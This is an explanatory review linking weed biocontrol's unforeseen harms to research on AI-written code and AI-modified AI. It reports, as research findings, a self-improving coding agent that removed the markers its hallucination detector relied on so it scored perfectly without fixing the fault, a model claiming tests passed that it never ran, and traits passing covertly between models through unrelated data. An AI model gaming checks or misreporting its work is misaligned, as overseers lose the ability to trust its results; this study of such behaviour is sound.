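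The weevil still preferred musk thistle after 28 generations in North America, which counts against one possible explanation, that it had evolved new tastes. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, put weevils in 32 cages, each with a branch of musk thistle and a branch of Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%. Larvae also grew faster on musk thistle. The one hint of adaptation was that larvae on Platte thistle grew better if their parents also came from Platte thistle.

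So the original tests measured the weevil's preference correctly, but musk thistle does not grow alongside Platte thistle in that part of Nebraska, and weevils that reached the area had only their second choice to eat. Arnett and Louda point out that this could happen wherever biological control succeeds, because a successful insect makes its favourite food scarce. A choice test is a better guide to what the insect will eat in the first years after release, when the weed is still abundant, than in the decades that follow.

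### The moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* in Florida

The caterpillars of this Argentine moth eat prickly pear cacti. Australia, which has no native prickly pears, released the moth in 1926, and it quickly brought the introduced ones under control. Tests had shown that the caterpillars could develop on nearly every kind of prickly pear but not on plants other than cacti. Those results were accurate, and Australia has reported no lasting harm to other plants.

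In 1957 the moth was released on the Caribbean island of Nevis, this time to control native prickly pears that people considered weeds. The United States thought about releasing it in the 1960s but decided not to, partly to protect the prickly pears that Mexican farmers grow. Biologists found it in Florida in 1989, 32 years after its release on Nevis. It may have spread by itself or arrived on nursery plants.

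Louda and colleagues report that the moth damaged up to 90% of the plants they studied of one common Florida cactus, and that 15% of the monitored plants died. The moth has also hindered efforts to restore a rare cactus that had already lost much of its habitat. The common cactus grows all around the Gulf of Mexico, so the moth could spread through it to the many native cacti of Mexico and the south-western United States.

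The host-range tests had correctly identified the plants at risk, but the planners mistakenly considered only the island where the moth would be released. Hinz and colleagues think they should have expected it to reach the United States. The eventual damage is still uncertain. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) cites a survey of Nevis and neighbouring St Kitts that found no extinctions 50 years after the release.

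### Gall flies, deer mice and hantavirus

In the early 1970s, researchers released two European gall flies in North America against spotted and diffuse knapweed. The flies lay eggs in the flower heads, and the larvae spend the winter there. The flies were a success by the standard of host-range testing, because they still fed only on their intended hosts more than 30 years later. The flies reduced the number of knapweed seeds but did not stop the weed from spreading, so both became extremely common.

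Deer mice learned to eat the larvae. In areas full of knapweed, larvae make up at least half of the mice's diet in most months and 85% in the hardest part of winter. Deer mice are also the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that can cause a lung disease in people that kills about 37% of patients.

Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, trapped deer mice at eight sites in western Montana each spring from 2001 to 2003. Each site had one plot with little knapweed and two with a lot. The researchers tested the adult mice's blood for hantavirus antibodies. In 2002 and 2003, plots with a lot of knapweed had about twice as many mice as plots with little, and more than three times as many mice with antibodies.

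A drought in 2000 helped separate the effect of the larvae from that of the knapweed. It cut the number of larvae in the dense knapweed by 70%, while the area covered by the plant hardly changed over the next three years. In spring 2001, the dense plots had no more mice than the sparse ones, which suggests that the mice depended on the larvae and not on the shelter of the plants.

The evidence about the virus is weaker than the evidence about the mice. Over all three years, the difference in the number of mice with antibodies was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the difference in the proportion with antibodies was not (p = 0.065). Pearson and Callaway did not count human infections. More infected mice near houses would plausibly mean more human exposure, but the study does not show that the flies led to any human illness.

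No one published this connection for more than 30 years. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the human disease first emerged in 1993, about two decades after the flies' release. Testers in 1970 could not have predicted the disease, but they could have asked which animals would eat the larvae if the flies became abundant. Host-range testing leaves out that question because it covers only what the insect eats.

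Suckling and Sforza were less worried. They called the effect on the mice hypothetical and argued that it would last only until the knapweed declined or something else changed. This is not very reassuring, since the flies had already gone three decades without controlling the knapweed.

### The tamarisk beetle and the willow flycatcher

The tamarisk beetle strips the leaves from saltcedar, or tamarisk, an introduced shrub. The endangered southwestern willow flycatcher nests in saltcedar where native trees are missing for reasons other than the saltcedar itself. A host-range test would not detect any danger to the bird, because it measures damage to other plants, and damage to saltcedar is the intended result.

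The United States stopped people from moving the beetle between states after it had reduced nesting habitat in some places. Suckling and Sforza rated the possible harm as moderate but still hypothetical. As of 2014, they had found no reports of nests failing because of leaf loss, and the birds can also eat the beetles. The restriction was therefore a precaution based on lost habitat rather than a response to a measured fall in bird numbers.

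The main recommendation from the knapweed study would help with the gall flies but not with the saltcedar beetle. Pearson and Callaway concluded that an agent's effectiveness matters as much as its diet, because an agent that controls its weed also reduces its own food supply and numbers. But the beetle puts the flycatcher at risk because it is effective, and a more effective agent would only remove the saltcedar faster. Removing a weed can also make room for other weeds. After a beetle suppressed St John's wort in North America, several other weeds became worse, and Suckling and Sforza rated that harm as moderate to major.

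### Harms that people predicted, and harms they missed

People intended or knowingly risked some of this damage. Those who released the moth on Nevis intended it to kill native cacti. Those who released the thistle weevil knew that it might feed on native thistles, but in the 1960s they cared far more about pasture. They underestimated how much damage it would do.

Hinz and colleagues collected 132 recorded cases of insects and other agents attacking plants they were not meant to attack. They judged that 70 of these were predicted, or could have been from what was known before release. Because this figure combines the two groups, it does not show how often regulators knowingly accepted the damage. In 21 of the 70 cases, the testers had underestimated the extent of the damage.

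In 58 of the other 62 cases, nobody had tested the plant. In the remaining four, researchers had tested it and wrongly judged it safe. In one, they had used only choice tests on a seed-feeding beetle, but outdoors the beetle's breeding season did not always match the weed's, so at times the beetle had no choice. In another, they tested one population of a moth and released a different one. None of the four cases involved significant harm.

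These figures give a rough idea of the tests' sensitivity. The testers foresaw 70 of the 74 attacks on plants they had tested, or 95%, but they foresaw or could have foreseen only 53% of all 132 attacks. Nearly all of the difference comes from which plants they chose to test.

The 95% figure may be too high. A second thistle weevil, *Larinus planus*, went through more modern tests in 1990 that included five native North American thistles. It laid eggs on two of them and its larvae began to develop, but no adults emerged. The tester concluded that the weevil was "unlikely to form significant populations on them". In 1999, biologists in Colorado found it on Tracy's thistle, a variety of one of those two species. It destroyed 75% of the plant's main seed-producing flower heads. Tracy's thistle flowers when the weevil lays its eggs, which made it a better host outdoors than the laboratory results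 suggested. Hinz and colleagues count this as an attack that was predicted but whose size was underestimated, but it could reasonably count as a fifth wrong verdict.

### The overall record

Serious harm is rare in both of the large reviews.

| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents released against weeds | 512, up to 2012 | 457, up to 2008 |
| Agents recorded attacking other plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
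| Agents with actual or potential effects on whole populations of those plants | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The last row differs partly because Hinz and colleagues discuss the cactus moth separately, as an agent that did harm in a region where nobody had meant to release it. Their count in the second row may be higher because they searched more widely, including unpublished reports and personal communications.

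Hinz and colleagues found that 14.8% of releases up to 1960 led to attacks on other plants, compared with 5.3% of those from 1991 to 2008. Better testing probably explains much of the decline, and stricter regulators may explain some. But some of the decline may be because recent releases have had less time to cause attacks. An insect released in 2005 had been in the field for only 14 years when the review appeared, and the thistle weevil took about 25 years to reach the Nebraska preserves.

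Weed control also has large benefits. EPPO, a plant-protection organisation covering Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises an analysis in which 65.7% of the targeted weeds came under some degree of control. Stricter rules could reduce those benefits. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, examined five successful agents in the United States and concluded that regulators would probably approve none of them today. The original tests of those five had generally predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it.

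### Whether few recorded harms means few harms

Few of the candidate insects may have been dangerous to begin with, so a serious-harm rate below 1% does not mean that the tests catch 99% of dangerous ones. The agents counted also include insects that died out after release and so had no chance to do harm. About 36% of agents released in New Zealand failed to establish. If the same was true worldwide, the four harmful agents that Suckling and Sforza counted would be 1.2% of those that survived, still a low figure.

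The larger problem is that researchers seldom look for harm. New Zealand's surveys, probably the most thorough, have found eight agents attacking plants other than their targets, which is 16% of the 50 agents released there but 24% of the 33 surveyed systematically. Elsewhere, many records come from chance observations. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* cites a recent review arguing that further attacks may go undetected or unreported.

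Both large reviews argue that a serious decline in a native plant would probably have attracted attention. This is plausible for a well-known plant in a country with many botanists, but less so for a sparse plant on remote land. Of the ten cases that Louda and colleagues examined, only Platte thistle had population measurements from before the agent arrived. Without them, the decline would have been much harder to recognise or to blame on the weevil.

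We can conclude very little about indirect harm from the low figures. Hinz and colleagues left it out because so few examples were documented. Suckling and Sforza looked for it and found four cases they rated as moderate or worse, two of them hypothetical. They also cite a New Zealand study that looked for one kind of indirect effect, in which an introduced insect feeds predators or parasites that then attack other species, and found no cases. This is some evidence that harm by that route is not frequent, but the study did not cover other indirect effects, such as the loss of nesting sites.

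Surveys can miss harm by coming too late as well as too early. Louda and colleagues describe a survey in a remote Hawaiian forest, where researchers collected caterpillars and reared 216 parasitic insects from them. Of these, 83% belonged to three species that people had introduced to control farm pests, two of them in 1942. Only 3% were native. The native parasites may always have been rare, or the introduced ones may have displaced them decades earlier. Without a count from before the releases, researchers could not tell which.

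## Repository studies of AI-written code after it is merged

A public code repository keeps every version of a program, with the date and author of each change. Researchers can use these records to follow AI-written code after a project accepts it, much as botanists follow a plant through dated specimens. The software records are more complete, because anyone can look up the commit (a saved set of changes) that altered a given line. However, they show when code was changed and give only indirect evidence of whether it did harm. The records of AI-written code also cover a short period, because AI-written commits became common only in mid-2025.

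### Warnings in 302,600 AI-written commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for faults that software can detect. They collected about 302,600 commits from 6,299 public repositories, each commit bearing the name of one of five AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin). They used static analysis, which checks code against a list of rules without running it, on each changed file before and after the commit. They attributed a warning to the commit if it appeared only afterwards and was on a line the commit had changed.

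The share of commits that introduced at least one warning ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of work people give each tool. Of the 484,366 warnings, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain. Another 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% security. Only about 9% of commits introduced any warnings, but those commits introduced an average of 17.5 each.

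A warning is weak evidence of harm, much as a weedy trait is weak evidence that a plant will invade. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and judged 85.9% of them to be real issues, but a real issue may never affect anyone. An unused variable, one of the most common code smells, usually has no effect. By contrast, Copilot replaced a number in an Intel project with a named constant that it never defined. The script failed when it ran, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

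Some warnings concern harm that depends on a later change. In the program hysteria2, Copilot wrote a system command in a form that would let an attacker run other commands if text from an untrusted source reached it. Even if the line was safe when written, an edit to a different part of the program could have made it dangerous months later. A later commit removed the risk.

Static analysis also misses any fault that breaks none of its rules. The wrong block size in the translated version of Bun, for example, was a valid number. Liu and colleagues report that their method caught 100% of the real issues in the hand-checked sample, but the sample contained only items the tools had already flagged, so it could not have revealed any fault the tools missed.

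To see how long the warnings lasted, the researchers looked for each one in the latest version of its repository. They found 22.7% still there, including 21.3% of those less than three months old and 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers removed warnings at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the older ones would remain. Perhaps developers remove most warnings within weeks or not at all, or perhaps the older commits came from different kinds of project. A warning also counted as gone if somebody had deleted the whole file.

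The 22.7% survival rate is less certain than the size of the study suggests. The error rates from the hand check imply that about half of the warnings in the checked sample had survived, roughly twice the overall share. That sample may be unusual, since it came only from commits the researchers had already verified by hand. But the warnings are so concentrated that a few commits with hundreds each could also change the overall figure substantially.

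Liu and colleagues caution that the number of surviving warnings had passed 100,000 by February 2026. More than half of the warnings they tracked were under three months old, because the number of AI-written commits was growing quickly. The total of surviving warnings could keep rising even if the typical AI-written commit were getting better, a weakness it shares with running totals of herbarium specimens.

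The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether AI tools introduce more warnings than people do. Liu and colleagues deliberately left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so code that looks human-written may not be. The AI-written commits in the study removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

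In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a study that would supply a baseline. They will take problems that developers fixed before 2021, restore each project to its state just before the fix, and have AI agents write their own fixes. They will then run the same static analysis on the human and AI versions. This design would give humans and AI the same task, which repository records cannot ensure. However, the projects are public, so the models may have seen the human fixes during training.

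### How long AI-written lines last

Other researchers have compared AI-written and human code by measuring how long a line lasts before somebody changes or deletes it. One reason was a worry that projects accept AI-written code quickly and soon have to rewrite it.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. They tracked the lines until the end of 2025, which allowed at least five months of follow-up for each. Because how often code is rewritten varies widely between projects, they compared AI-written lines only with human-written lines in the same repository.

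Developers changed AI-written lines at a 17% lower rate than human-written lines (hazard ratio 0.83) when each pull request counted equally. By the end of the study, they had changed 28.0% of the AI-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written lines. When each line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with a margin of error from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

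Rahman and colleagues use an example to show why it matters whether results are weighted by line or by pull request. In it, a project accepts 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines but only 1% of the pull requests. The share of lines is the right measure for the code as a whole, and the share of pull requests is the right measure for what usually happens to a contribution.

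The lower hazard came almost entirely from Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Code from Devin, which its maker markets as a more autonomous engineer, lasted about as long as human code. Timing may explain some of the difference. The median pull request from Copilot and the other supervised tools was merged in mid-June 2025, while the median human one was merged in early April. When the researchers compared only code from the same repository and month, the hazard ratio for the supervised tools rose from 0.76 to 0.96. That estimate is imprecise because few repositories accepted both kinds of code in the same month.

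It is therefore doubtful that AI-written code lasts longer than human code. But the study is evidence against the idea that AI-written code is disposable. In the first two weeks, when disposable code should fare worst, the hazard ratio was 1.01, which means there was almost no difference between AI-written and human code.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether models could predict, at the time of merging, which files containing AI-written code would later change. They scored each model by how often it ranked a file that later changed above one that did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used the words and short phrases in the code scored 0.70, while a simpler model that used only the size of the file and how often it had changed in the previous three months scored 0.78.

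The first model was also little help in finding the lines that would change. Of the tenth of lines it ranked highest in each file, 36.7% later changed, compared with 39.7% of the longest lines. Predicting when files would change was harder still. When models sorted the changed files into four periods, from within a day to more than a month, the best scored about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

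For a reviewer with limited time, then, a file's large size and frequent changes are better reasons for a second look than any of the code features this model used. A current AI reviewer might get more from the text than a model that counts words, because it can work out what the code does. But even a perfect prediction would only show that someone was going to change the file, and most changes are harmless.

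### Why "modified" does not mean "harmful"

Developers may rewrite a line that has no faults, for example because customers now want something else. Judging by commit messages, 38.3% of the commits that altered AI-written lines in the same study added features or made other improvements, and 35.6% fixed bugs. For human-written lines, the figures were 35.4% and 32.5%.

Assuming that unchanged code is safe would be a worse mistake, because a line with a hidden flaw survives until somebody notices it. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool, so the program could wait forever if the server did not respond. Liu and colleagues found the line still in the latest version, and a survival study would count it as durable. Unused code and tests also last well, and tests made up a larger share of the lines from supervised AI tools than of the human-written lines.

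Counting only corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) comes closer to measuring harm than counting all changes. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, measured both for code merged into 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For all changes, the hazard ratio for AI-written lines relative to human-written ones was 1.11 (margin of error 0.85 to 1.45), so they found no clear difference. For corrective changes, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12).

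After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines, or about 13 more AI-written lines in every 1,000. The relative difference is large, but bug fixes changed fairly few lines of either kind. The gap opened soon after merging and then stayed roughly constant.

A team that distrusts AI-written code may search it harder and so fix more bugs in it, even if it has no more bugs than human-written code, just as botanists collect more specimens of a plant once it becomes notorious. Static analysis partly avoids this bias because it applies the same rules to all the code. Xia and Miller found that AI-written commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human ones, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. Some of the supposedly human commits probably also contained AI-written code, which would make the measured differences too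 small.

The rate at which AI-written code was changed, relative to human code, varied enormously between projects. It was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This suggests that review may help, but the rate includes changes of every kind, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too. Review and the five other project characteristics in the model explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

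These studies also miss most indirect harm, because they follow each line only within its own repository. Modern programs rely heavily on shared packages. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2020) reports that JavaScript projects used a median of 10 packages directly, and that projects with fuller records used a median of 683 when the count included the packages those packages relied on. If a fault in one of these packages breaks a shop's website, a repository study may record a one-line bug fix in the package but not the harm to the shop.

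### How measurement choices decide the result

Published studies disagree about whether AI-written code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much of the disagreement could come from method. They analyzed the pull requests from their earlier study in 88 ways, each with a different combination of defensible choices. Half of these analyses covered Devin, and half covered the supervised tools (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

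For Devin, the result depended mainly on how the analysis estimated uncertainty. The table covers the 22 versions of the analysis that compared Devin's code with human code across all the repositories.

| Assumption about the lines | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Lines from the same pull request may change together | 9 | 13 | 0 |
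| Lines from the same repository may change together | 3 | 18 | 1 |

The first assumption is clearly wrong. If a developer reformats a 5,000-line file, treating the lines as independent turns one person's decision into 5,000 pieces of evidence. Smith's analysis had the same problem with closely related pines. Under the most cautious assumption, Devin's code changed sooner in only three versions of the analysis, about as many as the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random.

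The other 22 versions of the Devin comparison compared code only within the same repository, and none showed a clear difference under that cautious assumption. This doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contained both, so the comparison could detect a difference only if one changed more than three times as fast as the other.

The results for Devin also depended on how the code was weighted. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers changed only 4.8% of it during the study. In the comparison across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted equally, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each block of neighbouring lines did. Requiring at least eight months of follow-up raised the line-weighted ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. This increase occurred because the requirement removed that large pull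 request and many others from the sample, so it does not show that problems emerge with time.

The researchers also compared ways of tracking a line as its file changes. The simplest method uses the line's number, and it makes errors when somebody inserts another line above. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the changes this method recorded were real, compared with 98.7% for a method that tracked the line's text.

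The results for the supervised tools were more consistent. Under the cautious assumption, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 versions of the analysis, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. Most of the effect came from Copilot. Together, the 44 versions support the earlier finding better than any single analysis could, although they all cover the same repositories and the same few months.

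The finding about bug fixes is less certain. Rahman and colleagues applied an approximation of Xia and Miller's method to their own data and identified bug-fix commits in two ways. Identifying them with keyword rules gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, meaning fewer fixes to AI-written code, while identifying them with language models gave 1.37, meaning more. Neither result was statistically significant.

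The language models' labels matched human labels more closely than the keyword rules' did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as two people labeling independently, and the keyword rules scored 0.38. So the more reliable method gave a result fairly close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, and the smaller dataset may have been too small to confirm it. However, after the researchers corrected for the models' errors, bug fixes made up about a quarter of the commits that changed code, whether AI or humans had written it.

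A third group, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, avoided part of this problem by verifying that follow-up changes were fixes. According to Rahman and colleagues, the group found that 3.68% of AI-written pull requests had a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. It therefore seems more likely than not that AI-written code has needed somewhat more fixing soon after merging. But people and AI tools may have been doing different kinds of work, and it would take a controlled trial to separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of the task.

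### How long security flaws have stayed hidden

The survival studies followed code for about a year at most. Security flaws in older, largely human-written software have often stayed hidden for much longer.

| Source | Flaws studied | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Flaws in open-source packages | First version listed as affected to public disclosure | 218 weeks, typically |
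| Blessing and colleagues | Flaws in cryptographic libraries | Release of the first affected version to release of the fix | 4.18 years, median |
| Federal Times, on a RAND study | Undisclosed flaws of interest to governments | Life expectancy of the flaw | 6.9 years, average |

GitHub's figure of 218 weeks, based on data up to September 2020, is probably too long, as the company acknowledged. Security notices often say that a flaw affects a certain version "and before". GitHub counted from the earliest version this could include, but the flaw may have entered the code much later.

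In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) avoided this by measuring lifetimes only in software with good records of which versions each flaw affected. The median lifetime in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that encrypts internet traffic, was still more than four years. They left out flaws that the records linked to only one version, having found that such entries were almost always mistakes. If some were genuine, the true median would be lower. They also cite a study of the operating system OpenBSD that found an average of just over two years, so the delay differs between kinds of software.

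The longest estimate comes from RAND's collection of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, described in Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Governments might keep flaws of this type secret to spy on adversaries, and such flaws may well be harder to find than most. About 40% of them were still unknown to the public at the time of the study.

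These delays suggest that the studies of AI-written code have captured only a small part of any security harm. Suppose that each undiscovered flaw has the same chance of being found each year, and that half are found within 4.18 years. A study that follows code for one year would capture about 15% of the flaws, and a six-month study about 8%. The true shares could be lower, because published lifetimes leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

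### Whether automated searching shortens the delay

Those lifetimes come mostly from a period when people did much of the searching. Better tools could shorten them. The clearest evidence for this comes from fuzzing, an older technique in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, studied bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually fuzz-tests hundreds of open-source projects. The bugs it found had a median lifespan of 324 days. Once the service detected a bug, developers fixed it in a median of two days.

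The 324-day delay is much shorter than four years, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OSS-Fuzz classed only 21% of its bugs as security problems, and flaws that cause crashes may be easier to find than those that quietly give an attacker access. The researchers could trace only about a fifth of the 44,102 reports to the commit that probably caused the bug. The delay also depends heavily on the starting point used to measure it. An earlier study, which relied on the service's own detection records, found a median of five days to detection.

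AI tools can look for flaws that never cause a crash, so they could shorten the delay for many more kinds of bug, but none of these studies measures whether they have. Liu and colleagues' count of removed warnings shows that AI-written commits fix some existing problems, but not how old those problems were. The same commits added more security warnings than they removed.

The average age of newly discovered flaws would be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose the developers of a program normally find ten flaws a year, each about a year old. They then start using an AI tool that finds another 90 flaws in its first year, with an average age of six years. The average age at discovery rises from 1 year to 5.5 years, although the program has become much safer. It would be fairer to take all the code written in a given year and count how many of its flaws people had found after one year, two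 years and so on, though this would still miss the flaws that nobody ever finds.

Finding a flaw sooner also helps only if the repair reaches users in time. In GitHub's data, a fix typically came out 4.4 weeks after disclosure, and alerting the projects that used the faulty package took another 10 weeks. Developers had dealt with only about 30% of the alerts a month after receiving them. Projects that automatically received a pull request with the update installed it 13 days sooner than the others, but still took 33 days. Attackers can be faster. In the RAND study, the median time to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack was 22 days.

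## Experiments on the later effects of AI-made changes

Controlled experiments can provide the like-for-like comparisons that repository records lack. Researchers have also used them to study what happens when AI systems change other AI systems, or themselves. Most of this work used small models or models that developers have since replaced.

### Building on code that AI helped to write

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, producing 39 versions with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. The researchers excluded any version that failed its acceptance tests, so the trial compared how easily developers could extend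 code that already worked.

| Second-phase result | Code written with AI help | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But completion times varied so much that developers extending the AI-assisted code could plausibly have been anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A 38-minute delay would be more than a fifth of the median time for the other group, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial slowdown. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times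 are their own estimates.

The study randomized only which code the second developers received. In the first phase, Borg and colleagues gave AI tools to people who already liked using them, because others might have broken the rules. That group included more Java beginners, which could have biased the results against AI-assisted code. After adjusting for skill, the researchers estimated that code from habitual AI users scored about 0.1 points higher for quality after the second phase, a very small advantage.

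The two kinds of code seemed to deteriorate in different ways. Overcomplicated methods (blocks of code that do one job) got worse in 55% of the extended AI-assisted versions and 31% of the others. Passing too many bare numbers and pieces of text between methods, another flaw, appeared in 8% of the AI-assisted versions and 26% of the others. The researchers compared many types of flaw, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

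The trial covered one round of changes to a program of about 2,500 lines, and most people finished within five hours. If each round of AI-assisted work made the next one 5% slower, a change would take about 2.7 times as long after 20 rounds, but the trial could not have detected a 5% slowdown. Borg and colleagues cite a study of 806 GitHub projects in which work sped up after developers adopted Cursor, but warnings and complexity rose substantially. The trial took place in late 2024 and participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about agents that write whole features by themselves.

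### An agent that edits its own code

When an AI system changes itself, the changed version may make the next change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that works this way. They named it partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so they used tests instead.

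The agent consists of a fixed language model and a surrounding program that the agent can edit. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to produce a new version.

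In the main experiment, each new version first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents change existing software projects. If it could still edit code, it attempted another 50, and the strongest versions attempted 200 in total. Any version that ran and could still edit code entered the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On a 50-task sample of Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best versions on all of Polyglot, the rate rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was nearly a third smaller, probably because choosing the best of many versions on a small test favours those that happen to suit it. The remaining gain seems to be real. The best version from the SWE-bench run also did much better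 than the first when both used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59.5% against 19.0%).

A change's first test score was a poor guide to its eventual value. Twice in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, but later versions built on it scored higher than any before. A rule that rejected every version that scored lower than its parent would have ended that line. Poor changes also made further improvement harder when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version.

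In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program write special markers whenever a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use.

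One version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent, without fixing the fault. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. A developer who chose by score alone would have picked this version over the best one that did not cheat, which scored 1.67.

The researchers had hidden the detector from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide it. Hiding it wasn't enough here because the detector relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. A person reading the change could have seen that the markers were missing, which did not show in the score.

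Newer systems can change more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for modifying the agent. This could help the system find better ways to improve itself, but it leaves reviewers fewer fixed parts to rely on.

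*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of a version's descendants, which should help it keep changes whose benefits appear later. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so a reviewer who inspected it before release would not see the tools it makes afterward.

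### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some changes contain nothing that would look suspicious to a reviewer. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated part of the work on small models with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

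The researchers instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal. They then asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without including the instruction. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. They then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

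When a teacher favoured a particular animal, its students named that animal more often in many cases, though not for every animal. The effect was stronger for politicians. When the teacher's instruction favoured Donald Trump, one student named him in about 78% of its answers, while the comparison student did so in about 0.06%.

Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed the teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, since there must be some difference for the student to learn from. Restricting the teacher to single digits made the effect stronger, although the researchers had expected this to leave less room for a hidden signal.

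Ordinary prose can also pass on a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher wrote faithful paraphrases, and the researchers used two AI judges and keyword filters to remove samples that revealed the trait. Two of the five traits still passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly and one did not pass. The study used only GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model, and the researchers could not completely rule out subtle differences in meaning between the paraphrases.

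A student may pick up another model's trait without seeing that model's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a reinforcement learning method in which a student writes several answers, a judge model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The experiments showed that a judge's trait can reach the student through these scores alone, so someone who checked the student's training text for the judge's writing would find none.

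Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also miss the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up a related trait instead. Van der Weijden and colleagues found broader side effects in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training on numbers from the animal-loving teachers, the model gave a proper one-animal answer only about half the time, down from 99%. After training on numbers from teachers that favoured a politician, it refused fewer questions about politicians.

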